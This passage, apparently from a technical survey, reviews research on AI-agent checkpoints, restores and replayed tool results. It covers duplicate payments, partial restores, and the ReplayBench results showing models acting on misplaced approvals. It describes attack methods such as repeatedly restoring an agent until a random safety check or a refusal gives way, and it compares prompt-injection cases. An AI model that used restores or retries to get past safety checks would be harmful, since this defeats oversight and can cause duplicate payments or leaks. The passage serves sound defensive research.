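Two other systems delay irreversible actions until the surrounding work has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's actions into transactions. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them later, but it holds back the email and tells the agent only that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email.

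Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 messages that should not have been sent, for example because an earlier step had failed or the agent had chosen another plan.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing earlier actions after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
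| Atomix | 0 |

All the methods delivered another 500 messages that should have gone out. Two older techniques also sent no messages wrongly, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of special code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix holds back an action only if the developer marks it as irreversible. The fourth row shows that when the developer didn't do this, Atomix did more harm in this test than restoring a checkpoint.

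Restoring a checkpoint seems about as good as Atomix for completing tasks. When 30% of tool calls failed, agents with Atomix finished 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly, and agents that restored a checkpoint finished 16. Agents using the other methods finished two at most. In a larger comparison, with 114 trials and fewer failures, the rates were 59% with Atomix and 54% with checkpoints, again a statistical tie. The reason to use Atomix is therefore that it prevents unwanted actions.

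Holding back the payment wouldn't fit the $500 transfer well, because the agent wanted Bob's service to confirm that the money had arrived, which it can't do while the transfer is queued. A developer would have to release the transfer first, in its own transaction, and after a later crash, avoiding a second payment would again depend on whether the bank recognises a retry. Atomix stores idempotency keys so that retries can be recognised, but the prototype runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues checked its protection against duplicates after a crash only with small tests of the code. They don't claim that every action happens exactly once. They also point out that if a transaction contains two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no system outside the services involved can prevent that.

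*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system with stricter recovery rules. Cordon makes file changes in a temporary copy and puts outgoing actions in an "outbox", where each entry has an idempotency key and a status. It checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. After a crash, waiting and cancelled actions keep their status. Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it records the available information and leaves the case for review or for a corrective action such as a refund.

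Cordon also ties each approval to one task, one action, one destination and a period of time. In the deletion example, this would stop the employee from using Alice's approval for Bob, if the agent can delete data only through Cordon.

Chen, Dong and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows involved leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions, so the result is not evidence about duplicate payments. The researchers also tested undoing an agent's failed step, but only on local files. Cordon passed all 15 checks of whether work could continue afterwards. The standard restore command of Git, a program for tracking versions of files, passed none because it left dozens of stray changes behind.

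Both prototypes keep their records in local storage, so restoring the whole disk would also bring back an old outbox in which the payment is still waiting to be sent.

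## Five agent frameworks restored from a checkpoint

Restoring a whole disk returns every record on it to the same moment, but most agent frameworks restore only some of an agent's records. A restore may set back the agent's files but leave its conversation unchanged, so the agent continues from a combination of old and new records that never existed before. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues tested five frameworks to see how often this happens and what an attacker could do with it.

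### What each framework restores

LangGraph and CrewAI (a framework for teams of agents) save only their own records. Cline and Hermes (a general-purpose agent from Nous Research) save project files, and E2B saves a whole sandbox.

| Framework | When it saves | What a restore can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After each step | Project files and running programs |
| CrewAI | By default, when a task finishes | Project files and running programs |
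| Hermes | Before the agent changes files or runs certain destructive commands | Running programs, files over 10 MB and most of the conversation |
| Cline | After the agent changes files or runs commands | Running programs, files outside the project and, if the user chooses, either the project files or the task history |
| E2B | When the developer's program requests it | Anything outside the sandbox, which may include the framework's own records |

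Hermes performs a partial restore. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes's checkpoints are off by default because most users never restore one. When a user rolls back, Hermes restores the files and removes the latest turn from the conversation to match. This works if the agent changed the files during that turn. But if the user goes back five turns, the conversation still describes four turns of work that the files no longer contain.

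Hermes also skips any file the user has edited since the agent last wrote to it, unless the user asks for a full restore. This protects the user's edits, but it can leave a project with files from different times.

With LangGraph, the restore point also depends on a setting. LangChain's *Checkpointers* describes three "durability modes". The safest saves each step before the next one starts. The second saves while the next step is running, so a crash may lose the latest checkpoint. The fastest saves only when the program stops or pauses, so a crash before then loses the whole run. LangGraph can also keep long-term notes in a store separate from these checkpoints, so an agent restored to last week's conversation may still have this week's notes.

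Cline turns checkpoints on by default and tells users that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". That claim is reasonable for a bad edit to a project file, but none of the five frameworks can unsend an email that an agent has already sent.

### Execution continuity

State continuity, the property that Memoir protects, requires a program's state to move only forward. Restoring a checkpoint deliberately moves the state backward, so Wu and colleagues use a different property, which they call execution continuity. Agents carry security-relevant facts across a restore, such as "this file passed the malware check" or "the manager approved this payment". Execution continuity requires that these facts could all have held together in a valid run without any restore.

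Their model divides an agent into parts that change independently, such as the conversation, the files and the running programs. A checkpoint covers some set *K* of these parts. After a restore, the agent continues from

(*s*ᵢ for every part *i* in *K*, *ρ*ⱼ for every part *j* not in *K*, *W*),

where *s*ᵢ is the saved state of a part, *ρ*ⱼ is whatever state an unsaved part is in after the restore, and *W* is the outside world as it is now. An unsaved part can be newer than the checkpoint if it simply kept running, or older if it had to restart from scratch. Even a checkpoint that covers every part of the agent doesn't include *W*.

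A restore can break execution continuity in two ways. It may produce a combination of states that could never occur in an uninterrupted run, such as a passed malware check alongside a file that nobody checked. It may also produce a plausible combination that allows an improper next step, such as a second payment under a one-time approval.

The attacker in this model is weaker than a hostile host and can't change the checkpoints or the framework. But the attacker may influence the agent's instructions or a service it uses, and may cause an error that leads someone to restore the agent.

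### Five ways a restore can fail

Wu and colleagues identify five kinds of failure and illustrate each with an example:

- *Missing internal state.* The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent checks a deployment file in a temporary folder and records that it passed. After a crash, the system rebuilds the folder from a template, and the agent deploys a file that nobody has checked.
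- *Inconsistent saved parts.* The checkpoint has the necessary parts, but they come from different moments. An agent repairs a faulty file and the tests pass. The restore brings back the conversation from after the tests and the file from before the repair, so the agent submits the faulty file.
- *A changed outside world.* The saved state was correct when the framework saved it but no longer is. An agent has a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and the restored agent sends that person the next document.
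- *A different outcome on re-execution.* The agent repeats a step and gets another result. A release agent runs a random selection of tests and finds a defect, but crashes before recording it. After the restore, a new selection misses the defect and the agent releases the product.
- *An unrecorded external effect.* The agent acts on the outside world, and the restore removes its record of doing so. An agent requests a new access key from a cloud service, crashes before noting it, and requests another after the restore. The first key still works, but the agent has no record of it and so can't revoke it.

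Wu and colleagues use a rule about cause and effect to recognise inconsistent parts. If one saved part reflects an event, the other saved parts must reflect every earlier event that led to it. In the example above, the conversation includes the passed tests, so the saved files must include the repair that made the tests pass.

### Repeated chances at a favourable outcome

The fourth failure gets worse if someone can restore the agent many times. Suppose a randomised check wrongly approves a faulty product with probability *p*, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* runs approves it is

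1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 10%, this comes to 65% after ten runs and 88% after twenty. Wu and colleagues call this "retry amplification". It resembles the attack on the iPhone 5c, in which each restore removed the record of wrong guesses, but here the attacker doesn't have to guess and just waits for a lucky result. With E2B, the attempts can run in parallel in separate sandboxes.

Language models make this problem more common because their decisions often vary from run to run. A model that refuses a risky request nine times out of ten would probably accept it at least once in twenty independent attempts. In the systems they reviewed, Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism that limits repeated restores or ties a security decision to its first outcome. A developer could add one by storing the first result outside the restored state and reusing it whenever the agent repeats the check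 on the same material. The study didn't measure how many restores an attacker would need in practice.

### Three demonstrations

Wu and colleagues showed that three of these failures can cause serious harm:

| Framework | Outcome | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | The agent released software containing malware, because an earlier check had passed on a cleaned version | Missing internal state |
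| Cline | The agent applied a mail-forwarding rule to a real mailbox, although the user had authorised it only for a test mailbox | Changed outside world |
| LangGraph | The agent paid twice under one approval | Unrecorded external effect |

These workflows were adapted from public benchmarks and agent records, and the mailboxes belonged to a test service. In the Hermes and Cline cases, the attack also required the user to perform the restore. But the security check and the approvals were genuine, so looking for forged records would have found nothing wrong.

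In each case, the agent applied a valid decision to something the decision no longer covered. Storing the malware check's result with a hash of the checked files would let the release step detect that the files had changed. Similarly, a forwarding request that names its mailbox would be safer than one that applies to whichever mailbox is open.

Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved states whose meaning depended on the situation. The most common were "now", with 222 uses, and "current state", with 178. They recommend saving exact times, names and versions instead, so that a restored instruction still refers to the same thing.

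### How often the failures occurred

To measure how common the failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of the five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs, with DeepSeek-v4 as the language model. Of the tasks, 241 came from TerminalBench, a collection of command-line jobs, and 106 from AgentBench, which includes database queries and a simulated household.

AI agents did most of the analysis. One collected the records of a run, a second worked out which steps depended on which data, and a third flagged possible failures. A fourth then restored a checkpoint to see whether those failures occurred. It repeated the later steps three times to look for different outcomes.

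The table shows the percentage of runs with each failure. The figures for individual frameworks follow from the study's counts, with 347 runs each.

| Failure | All runs | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 67.2% | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% |
| Inconsistent saved parts | 28.2% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| Changed outside world | 11.4% | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
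| Different outcome | 67.7% | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% |
| Unrecorded external effect | 2.3% | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |

The first two rows mostly follow from the frameworks' designs. E2B saves files and running programs at the same moment, so it had neither failure. LangGraph and CrewAI keep their own records consistent but leave out the project files. Hermes and Cline save the files but must then match them to a conversation, which they often failed to do. Saving more of the agent did much less to prevent different outcomes, which occurred in half of E2B's runs.

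Wu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a security ranking, because the frameworks save at different times. E2B has no automatic save schedule, so the researchers chose to save after every tool call. A developer who saves less often would have to repeat more steps after a restore.

### What the percentages measure

The study counts only "security-relevant" failures, but it defines the term very broadly. Any data or result qualifies if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. A program that doesn't work, written by a restored coding agent, can count even if nobody has gained access or exceeded a permission. The 67.2% figure is therefore closer to a rate of unreliable restores than of security holes.

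The figure for different outcomes also lacks a comparison. Language models often take a different route when they run the same task twice without a restore. Unless we know how often that happened on these tasks, we can't tell how much of the 67.7% is due to restoring.

Wu and colleagues let each task finish and then restored one checkpoint at random. This may overstate the danger of ordinary crashes, because a framework would usually resume from the latest checkpoint, which leaves less time for the parts to fall out of sync. It may also understate the danger of deliberate restores, because an attacker would choose the most useful checkpoint.

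The rate of unrecorded external effects is low because few of the tasks involved sending a message, paying somebody or changing anything else that a restore can't undo, so 2.3% is a poor estimate for an agent that handles refunds all day. The other low rates need the same caution. For example, Cline never had a problem with a changed outside world in the 347 tasks, but the misdirected mail rule was a problem of that kind in Cline.

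CrewAI's zero in the same row is hard to interpret for another reason. Wu and colleagues attribute it to CrewAI saving at the start of each task, before the agent had relied on anything outside. But when they describe the experiment, they write that CrewAI saved at the end of each task, which is also its default.

The researchers checked all the results by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were genuine. The software missed 0.1% of failures overall, but 10% of the unrecorded external effects. This shows that the software applied the definitions accurately, but not whether the definitions are too broad.

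In a smaller test that gives better evidence of danger, Wu and colleagues built attacks for 30 of the confirmed failures and checked by hand that all 30 worked. If they chose the 30 at random, at least 88% of the confirmed failures were exploitable under the same conditions, at 95% confidence. Those conditions favour the attacker, who could supply some of the agent's instructions and might have had simpler ways to cause harm. The paper doesn't describe how serious each outcome was. Still, the attacks show that many of these failures can be harmful.

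### Acting before saving, or saving before acting

Since few benchmark tasks had external effects, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that did. They made two versions of each, one that acted and then saved a record of the action, and one that saved the record first. They caused a failure between the two operations, resumed from the latest checkpoint, and counted how often the agent repeated an action or skipped one that had never happened.

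| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These rates are high because the researchers always interrupted the agent at the worst moment. The rates don't measure how often real crashes happen at that moment, and the difference between 90 and 93 is too small to show that either order is better. The cash machine example suggested that changing the order only changes which mistake occurs, and this result confirms it for agents.

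A developer can still choose to risk the less harmful mistake, such as a missed newsletter rather than a second bank transfer. Wu and colleagues recommend avoiding both mistakes with mechanisms outside the checkpoint, such as transactions, idempotency keys or a permanent record of completed actions.

### What a framework should guarantee when it resumes

Developers can only plan for these failures if they know what a framework does after a restore. *Resume Means Resume*, by Sajjad Khan, proposes six rules:

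1. The agent continues from the last saved point.
2. Each external action happens at most once, unless someone deliberately starts a new branch.
3. If someone starts several branches from one pause and answers each differently, each branch follows its own answer.
4. The framework rejects invalid data instead of saving it.
5. Nobody can use one answer or approval twice by sending it again.
6. The same saved records always lead to the same decision about what to repeat.

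Khan also requires that the work can eventually finish, because a framework that refused every restart would satisfy all six rules. He describes the rules in TLA+, a language for modelling systems, and uses a program to check every state the model can reach, about 7.4 million in the largest version. A separate computer-checked proof covers models of any size. Both show that a system can follow all six rules at once, but not that any real framework does.

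Khan also proved that a framework can't handle a repeated answer correctly unless the request distinguishes a retry from a fork. Suppose a manager has approved a payment and a second, identical "yes" arrives for the same pause. The framework should ignore it if the network delivered the message twice (a retry), but act on it if a developer wants to try a second branch (a fork). When the messages in the two cases are identical, no program can handle both correctly, even by choosing at random. ACRFence's rule for replays and forks depends on the same distinction, but uses a language model to make it.

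### Where the frameworks broke the rules

Khan tested five frameworks using ordinary code instead of a language model, and recorded every external action in a separate log. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes "without re-running completed work", but in the test it reran a finished step after a crash. Its total was still correct because it had restarted the calculation from the beginning, so only the separate log showed that the action had happened twice. If the step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have been charged twice, and CrewAI's records would still have looked correct.

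LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after a pause for approval, but it did after a crash. According to LangChain, if one of several parallel steps fails, the finished ones don't run again. Khan found that this held when a step failed with an ordinary error, but when he killed the whole process after each of the first four save operations in a short program, LangGraph repeated finished work every time.

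LangGraph also ignored a changed answer. Khan resumed the same saved pause twice, first with "yes" and then with "no", and both runs followed the "yes", even though LangGraph had stored the "no". The same thing happened in all 80 runs with agents based on two Claude models. A person who returns to an earlier approval to refuse it can therefore trigger the action again.

A worse failure occurred when several processes answered the same pause at once. With 16 processes, LangGraph performed the approved action 16 times in every one of ten trials on each of two databases. It correctly ignored a repeated answer once the first run had finished, so someone could reuse the approval only while the approved step was running. If that step waits a minute for a language model, the approval stays reusable for about a minute.

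Khan first tried to block the extra answers when LangGraph saved them, but by then the approved action had already started. Khan's second repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it starts work, and only one claim can succeed. It stopped every duplicate in the tests, including those with processes on two different machines. Khan leaves it off by default because LangGraph uses the same function to inspect a paused agent as to resume one, so inspecting an agent could use up its approval.

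LlamaIndex Workflows may repeat earlier work in one of its modes, but its documentation tells developers to prepare for this. The tested version of pydantic-graph couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing. DBOS, a durable execution system that Khan tested for comparison, passed every test but took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to continue after an approval.

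These tests prove that the faults exist in particular versions from July 2026, such as LangGraph 1.2.9 and CrewAI 1.15.2. Khan doesn't estimate how often the faults affect real users. The differences between frameworks may matter more to a developer than any single fault, because a program that was safe in one framework can start repeating payments when it is moved to another.

### Checking whether a restore makes sense

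Even a framework that followed all six rules could restore an agent to an unsuitable point. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that works in two parts. The first part checks three people's calendars and suggests times, and the second picks a time and sends invitations. After the invitations have gone out, the first part turns out to have used outdated calendars. The framework can restore and repeat that part alone, but the invitations may be for a time that the new search will rule out.

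DART is a program that decides whether such a partial restore is acceptable. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies exactly which piece of work failed.
2. It looks for points in that piece where the work was complete enough to restart safely, using rules that people have reviewed in advance.
3. It ties checkpoints to those points.
4. It picks the latest checkpoint that wouldn't invalidate finished work elsewhere or cross an action marked as irreversible.

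If any step fails, DART blocks the partial restore and reruns the whole task. In the calendar example, it would block the restore because the second part had already used the suggested times.

Yang and colleagues examined 47 recoveries. DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, seven because of irreversible effects and five because other work depended on the result. They judged none of the 35 restores unsafe and none of the 12 blocks unnecessary. With only 35 cases, the true rate of unsafe restores could still be as high as 10%. In one scheduling test, agents restored from LangGraph's own checkpoints never completed the task. DART completed it after repeating one action, while rerunning the whole task meant repeating about 25.

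The fallback, a complete rerun, could send everyone a second invitation in the scheduling task. Yang and colleagues call a complete rerun "always safe but wasteful", but here it is safe only if something outside the agent recognises or cancels the first invitation. DART also depends on people describing the restart points and irreversible actions correctly, and it responds only to failures that the system detects, such as an error or a missing input.

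### Rewinding to improve an agent's work

In the cases so far, agents were restored after a crash, a mistake or an attack. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents rewind themselves whenever they get stuck. The agent chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and the project files to that point, then adds the note to the conversation.

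The tests used GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. Further tests removed one part of the system at a time, which shows what happens when an agent rewinds only partly.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Agents that rewound their conversation but not their files did worse than agents that couldn't rewind at all. Wu and colleagues treat this mixed state as a security problem, but it also makes agents worse at ordinary work, so developers have another reason to restore files and conversation together. Restoring both helped less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where it raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%.

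AgentRewind encourages agents to retry until their work passes a check, and repeated restores can defeat a security check in the same way. In the engineering tasks, the check was a fixed program that always gave the same result for the same files, so an agent that failed could pass only by producing different work. If the checker were a language model that sometimes gave different results for the same files, an agent could eventually pass without improving its work.

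Zhuang and colleagues state that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or other effects outside the project folder. The agent can record these effects in its note, but it writes the note mainly to record failed ideas and better strategies. If the note omits a payment made during the abandoned attempt, the agent may pay again during the next one.

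## Old tool results delivered to a new task

Agent systems often store the results of tool calls so that an agent can continue after a crash without calling the tools again. These results may stay in databases, queues and caches long after the task that produced them has ended. If an old result reaches another task, the agent can make mistakes even if nobody has restored a checkpoint.

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues call this failure "tool-result misbinding" in *TRAP*, and one of their examples involves two customer orders. Suppose an agent asks a shop's system to check order A, the system approves it, and the approval then turns up in a separate task about order B. The approval is genuine, unaltered and still correct for order A. But it is not evidence about order B, and the agent working on order B has no reason to act on order A.

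Binding a result to its context means recording details such as its call, task, order and time, and checking that they match the current situation before using the result. A signature can't replace this check, because it would only confirm that the shop's system approved order A.

### How ReplayBench works

Zhi and colleagues built the ReplayBench benchmark to measure how agents react to misplaced results. Its 19 scenarios include email, payments, prescriptions, software releases and smart homes. In a typical trial, task A calls a checking tool and gets a real result. The benchmark stores this result and delivers it unchanged to an agent working on task B. The agent can then take an action such as sharing a file. The tools are simulated, and a separate program checks whether the agent changed something it shouldn't have.

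The benchmark covers four kinds of mismatch:

| Mismatch | Example from file sharing |
|---|---|
| Wrong task | An approval to share one report arrives in a task about another report |
| Stale context | An approval arrives again after somebody has revoked it |
| Duplicate effect | An approval arrives again after the agent has already shared the report |
| Wrong order | An approval arrives at a point in the workflow where it isn't valid, for example after a cancellation |

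An old result can reach the agent from a database that a recovering task reads, a queue that delivers a stored message later, or a saved session. The tests used simple imitations of these systems, not copies of particular products. When the researchers compared all three routes using GPT-5.5 in two scenarios and two frameworks, the route made little difference, and between 70% and 100% of trials ended in an error.

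ReplayBench separately measures how often an old result reaches the agent, the agent requests a wrong action, the tool accepts that request, and the final state is wrong. Without protection, almost every old result reached the agent. The other three rates were nearly identical because the simulated tools did whatever the agent asked, so the outcome depended on the model's decision.

### Large differences between models, small ones between frameworks

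The main comparison covered eight models in three frameworks on seven of the scenarios, using only the wrong-task mismatch. Each of the 168 combinations had ten trials. The mean final-state error rate, the share of trials that ended with a wrong action carried out, was 64.9%.

| Model | Mean error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.7% | 93.3% to 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% | 83.8% to 100% |
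| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 79.0% to 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% | 73.8% to 92.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% | 64.3% to 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% | 48.6% to 73.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% | 12.4% to 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% | 0% to 4.8% |

Claude Opus 5's rate works out to about four errors in 210 trials, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to about 203. The framework means were much closer, at 0.686 for LangGraph, 0.655 for the OpenAI Agents SDK and 0.607 for LlamaIndex. The model accounted for 74% of the variation between combinations, the scenario for 6% and the framework for less than 1%.

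The software around a model can still matter. The three frameworks had similar error rates because none of them reliably stopped a misplaced result, so catching it depended on the model. If one framework had included a reliable check, the choice of framework would have accounted for much more of the variation in error rates. That choice also mattered for some models. In the email scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors in one framework and an error in every trial in another.

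A rate based on ten trials is imprecise. When Zhi and colleagues extended four of the combinations to 30 trials, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.70 to 0.87 in file sharing and from 0.80 to 0.93 in email, and stayed at 1.00 in calendar tasks. Qwen3.8-Max's rate in file sharing rose from zero to 0.07. The averages for whole models are more reliable because each covers about 210 trials, and the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

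The task instructions are a bigger reason for caution. In an email case the paper describes in detail, they allowed the agent to act on an approval already in view if its own check hadn't finished. An agent that sent the wrong attachment was arguably following instructions, and stricter ones might have reduced errors.

The researchers also made sure that the old result arrived, so the error rates estimate how often an agent goes wrong after receiving a misplaced result, not how often real systems misplace one.

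### Why the full benchmark gives 0.989

Zhi and colleagues also ran all 228 combinations of the 19 scenarios, four mismatches and three delivery routes. The mean error rate was 0.989. This is not directly comparable with 0.649, because the full run used only GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, and GPT-5.5 was among the more vulnerable models in the main comparison.

The mix of mismatches was also different. Three-quarters of the combinations involved a stale, duplicate or out-of-order result, and GPT-5.5 failed every trial of these. Its failure rate for wrong-task results was 0.954.

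Other models also did badly when the result concerned the right object at the wrong time. The researchers tested all eight models in the three frameworks on file sharing, for a total of 24 combinations per mismatch. The error rate was 1.00 in 22 combinations for stale results, 21 for duplicate results and 21 for out-of-order results. Most of the exceptions involved Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.8-Max rejected every approval for the wrong file but accepted every other mismatched approval.

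This is probably because a model can spot a wrong file by comparing two names, while a revoked approval looks the same as a valid one. Reading the text more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, so the model would have to check again or learn of the change some other way. These results therefore show less about a model's judgement than the wrong-task results do, but they are a good reason not to rely on it.

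Similarity between the two tasks had mixed effects. GPT-5.5 ignored a calendar result that arrived during an email task. In every file-sharing trial, however, it acted on an approval from a payee check, which had nothing to do with files. Similarity between the two objects made no clear difference.

### Labels and warnings

The obvious remedy is to give the model the missing information. The researchers tested this with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex in the file-sharing scenario, using approvals from another task.

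| What the model saw | Trials with an error |
|---|---|
| A very old approval, without any sign of its age | 10 of 10 |
| A very old approval, with fields showing its age and version | 6 of 10 |
| An approval after an unannounced change to the file | 10 of 10 |
| An approval, with a notice that somebody had revoked the authorisation | 2 of 10 |

Newer approvals led to an error in every trial, with or without the freshness fields. These approvals were for the wrong file, so accurately labeling them as recent gave the model no reason to reject them.

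The evidence that the fields helped is weak even for very old approvals. If they had no effect, a split as uneven as ten against six would occur by chance about 9% of the time. In the main comparison, the same model also made only seven errors in ten trials of a similar file-sharing task without any such fields.

The revocation notice had a much clearer effect, since a split of ten against two would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. In one successful run, the model mentioned that the authorisation had been revoked and did not share the file. In one failed run, it received the same type of notice but didn't mention it and shared the wrong file. An error rate of 20% would be far too high for payments or medical records.

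A label showing a result's age also leaves the model to decide how old is too old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), a study of when agents should repeat a tool call, points out that the limit depends on what the result describes. A stock price may be out of date within seconds, while a list of United Nations members can stay correct for years. An approval can be valid for a month or lapse a minute after the manager gives it, so its age alone doesn't show whether it is still valid.

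General warnings seem to help even less than specific ones. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks with 20 types of attack, including replay. Adding a short safety prompt to the user's request lowered the overall success rate of the attacks from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt substantially reduced the success of some attacks, such as theft of login details, but increased the success of others.

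### Models that resist injected instructions

Developers already train and test models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Zhi and colleagues checked whether this also protects against misplaced results. They delivered the same approval both unchanged and with an added instruction to ignore the user's task and act on the wrong object. The table shows how often each version led to an error.

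| Model | Email: unchanged result | Email: added instruction | Files: unchanged result | Files: added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted on the misplaced approval every time it arrived unchanged, but never when the same approval came with the malicious instruction. The instruction seems to have made the model more careful, while an unchanged result contains nothing suspicious to prompt that care. In an email case that the researchers examined closely, the model rejected the instruction and then repeated its check of the correct attachment.

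Qwen3.8-Max showed the reverse pattern in file sharing, with two errors in ten trials with an added instruction and none without one. A good score on injection tests doesn't show that a model will handle misplaced results well, or vice versa.

### Call identifiers, one-shot tickets and state epochs

Zhi and colleagues then tested three checks at the tool gateway, the software that passes requests and results between the model and its tools.

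*Call identifiers* stop a misplaced result before it reaches the model. The gateway gives every tool call an identifier, tracks which calls are waiting for an answer, and passes on a result only if its identifier matches one of them. If an approval from task A arrives during task B, its identifier differs from that of the waiting call, so the gateway withholds it.

*One-shot tickets* let the model see the old result but limit what it can do next. Every action that changes something must come with an unused ticket for the current session. A ticket from task A fails this check because it either belongs to another session or has already been used. The check works much like the single-use approval tokens in *ACRFence*, provided that the gateway records which tickets agents have used.

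*State epochs* give each object a version number that goes up whenever somebody revokes an approval, completes an action or cancels one. The gateway allows an action only if the number stored with the result equals the object's current number. If a manager approves sharing a report at epoch 4 and then revokes the approval, the report moves to epoch 5 and the old approval no longer works.

The tests used GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex in five settings: wrong-task results in email, and all four mismatches in file sharing. The table shows the range across these settings.

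| Check | Old result reached the model | Model requested the wrong action | Wrong final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call identifiers | Never | Never | Never |
| One-shot tickets | Always | 90–100% of trials | Never |
| State epochs | Always | 80–100% of trials | Never |

Without a check, 70% to 100% of trials ended in the wrong state. All three checks reduced this to zero because they compare recorded values in ordinary code and don't depend on how the model judges the result. With tickets or epochs, GPT-5.5 still made the wrong request nearly every time, but the gateway refused it.

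A simpler check that compared only the object's name in the result with the name in the task was much less effective. It stopped approvals for the wrong file, but it let the agent share the same file twice. It also allowed the wrong action in all ten trials with a stale approval and all ten with an out-of-order one.

The three successful checks had the same scores, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose an approval arrives on time, in answer to the right call, and the manager revokes it before the agent acts. The call identifier would still match, but an epoch would reveal the change. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this interval between check and action. Tool Fuser, one of its proposed defences, substantially shortens the interval, but the agent still needs to check the current state when it acts.

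An epoch check, by contrast, can miss an approval delivered to the wrong task. If an approval for order A reaches a task about order B and nobody has changed order A, the approval's epoch may still be current. The epoch check stopped every wrong-task error in the tests, but it would be safer to also check that the approval belongs to the task.

None of the checks blocked a legitimate action when the researchers turned off the replay, set up a state in which one new action was valid, and let the agent request a new approval. They didn't measure what happens when a crash delays a genuine result, which is the case stored results are meant to handle. If the gateway lost its list of waiting calls in that crash, it would reject the result. If somebody restored the gateway to an earlier state, a used ticket could look unused again.

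### Responses sent to the wrong client

Results can reach the wrong recipient without an attacker's help. This could happen with the official TypeScript kit for building Model Context Protocol (MCP) software, which is widely used. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), published in February, records that versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 could send one client's data to another, and rates the severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10.

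The advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), describes two related faults. One arises when a server uses a single connection handler for several clients. The kit's standard client numbers its requests from zero, so different clients use the same numbers:

1. Client A sends its request 0. The handler notes that answer 0 should go to A.
2. Before the answer is ready, client B sends its own request 0. The handler replaces the note, so answer 0 should now go to B.
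3. The server finishes A's request and sends the answer to B.

The other fault arises when one server object is connected to several clients, each with its own handler. Progress messages for client A, or questions for its user, may then go to client B. Some final answers can also go to the wrong client, depending on when each client connected.

MCP had call identifiers at the time, but they did not have to be unique across clients. A version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) only barred a requester from reusing an identifier within a session, so two clients could both use zero. The call-identifier check in ReplayBench would have the same weakness if two tasks could have waiting calls with the same number.

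The program that handles the results also has to attach the right identifier. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each of Claude's tool requests has a unique identifier, which the developer's program sends back with the result. If a faulty program labels an old cached result with the current request's identifier, the result will match the request.

Version 1.26.0 of the MCP kit fixed the flaw by raising an error when a server tries to reuse a handler or server object in these ways. Developers whose servers reused these objects still have to change them to create separate ones. The flaw never affected servers that already created separate objects or had only one client. It also affected software built on the kit: GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that versions of the package mcp-handler before 1.1.0 allowed the faulty kit, so tool results and login information could leak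 between clients.

Neither advisory mentions a victim or an agent that acted on somebody else's answer. The misdirected answers were also new, so this is a case of misdelivery rather than replay. The severity score mainly reflects a leak of private data, with a low risk of data being altered. ReplayBench suggests that the score may understate the danger for agents, since most of the models it tested often acted on an approval meant for another task.

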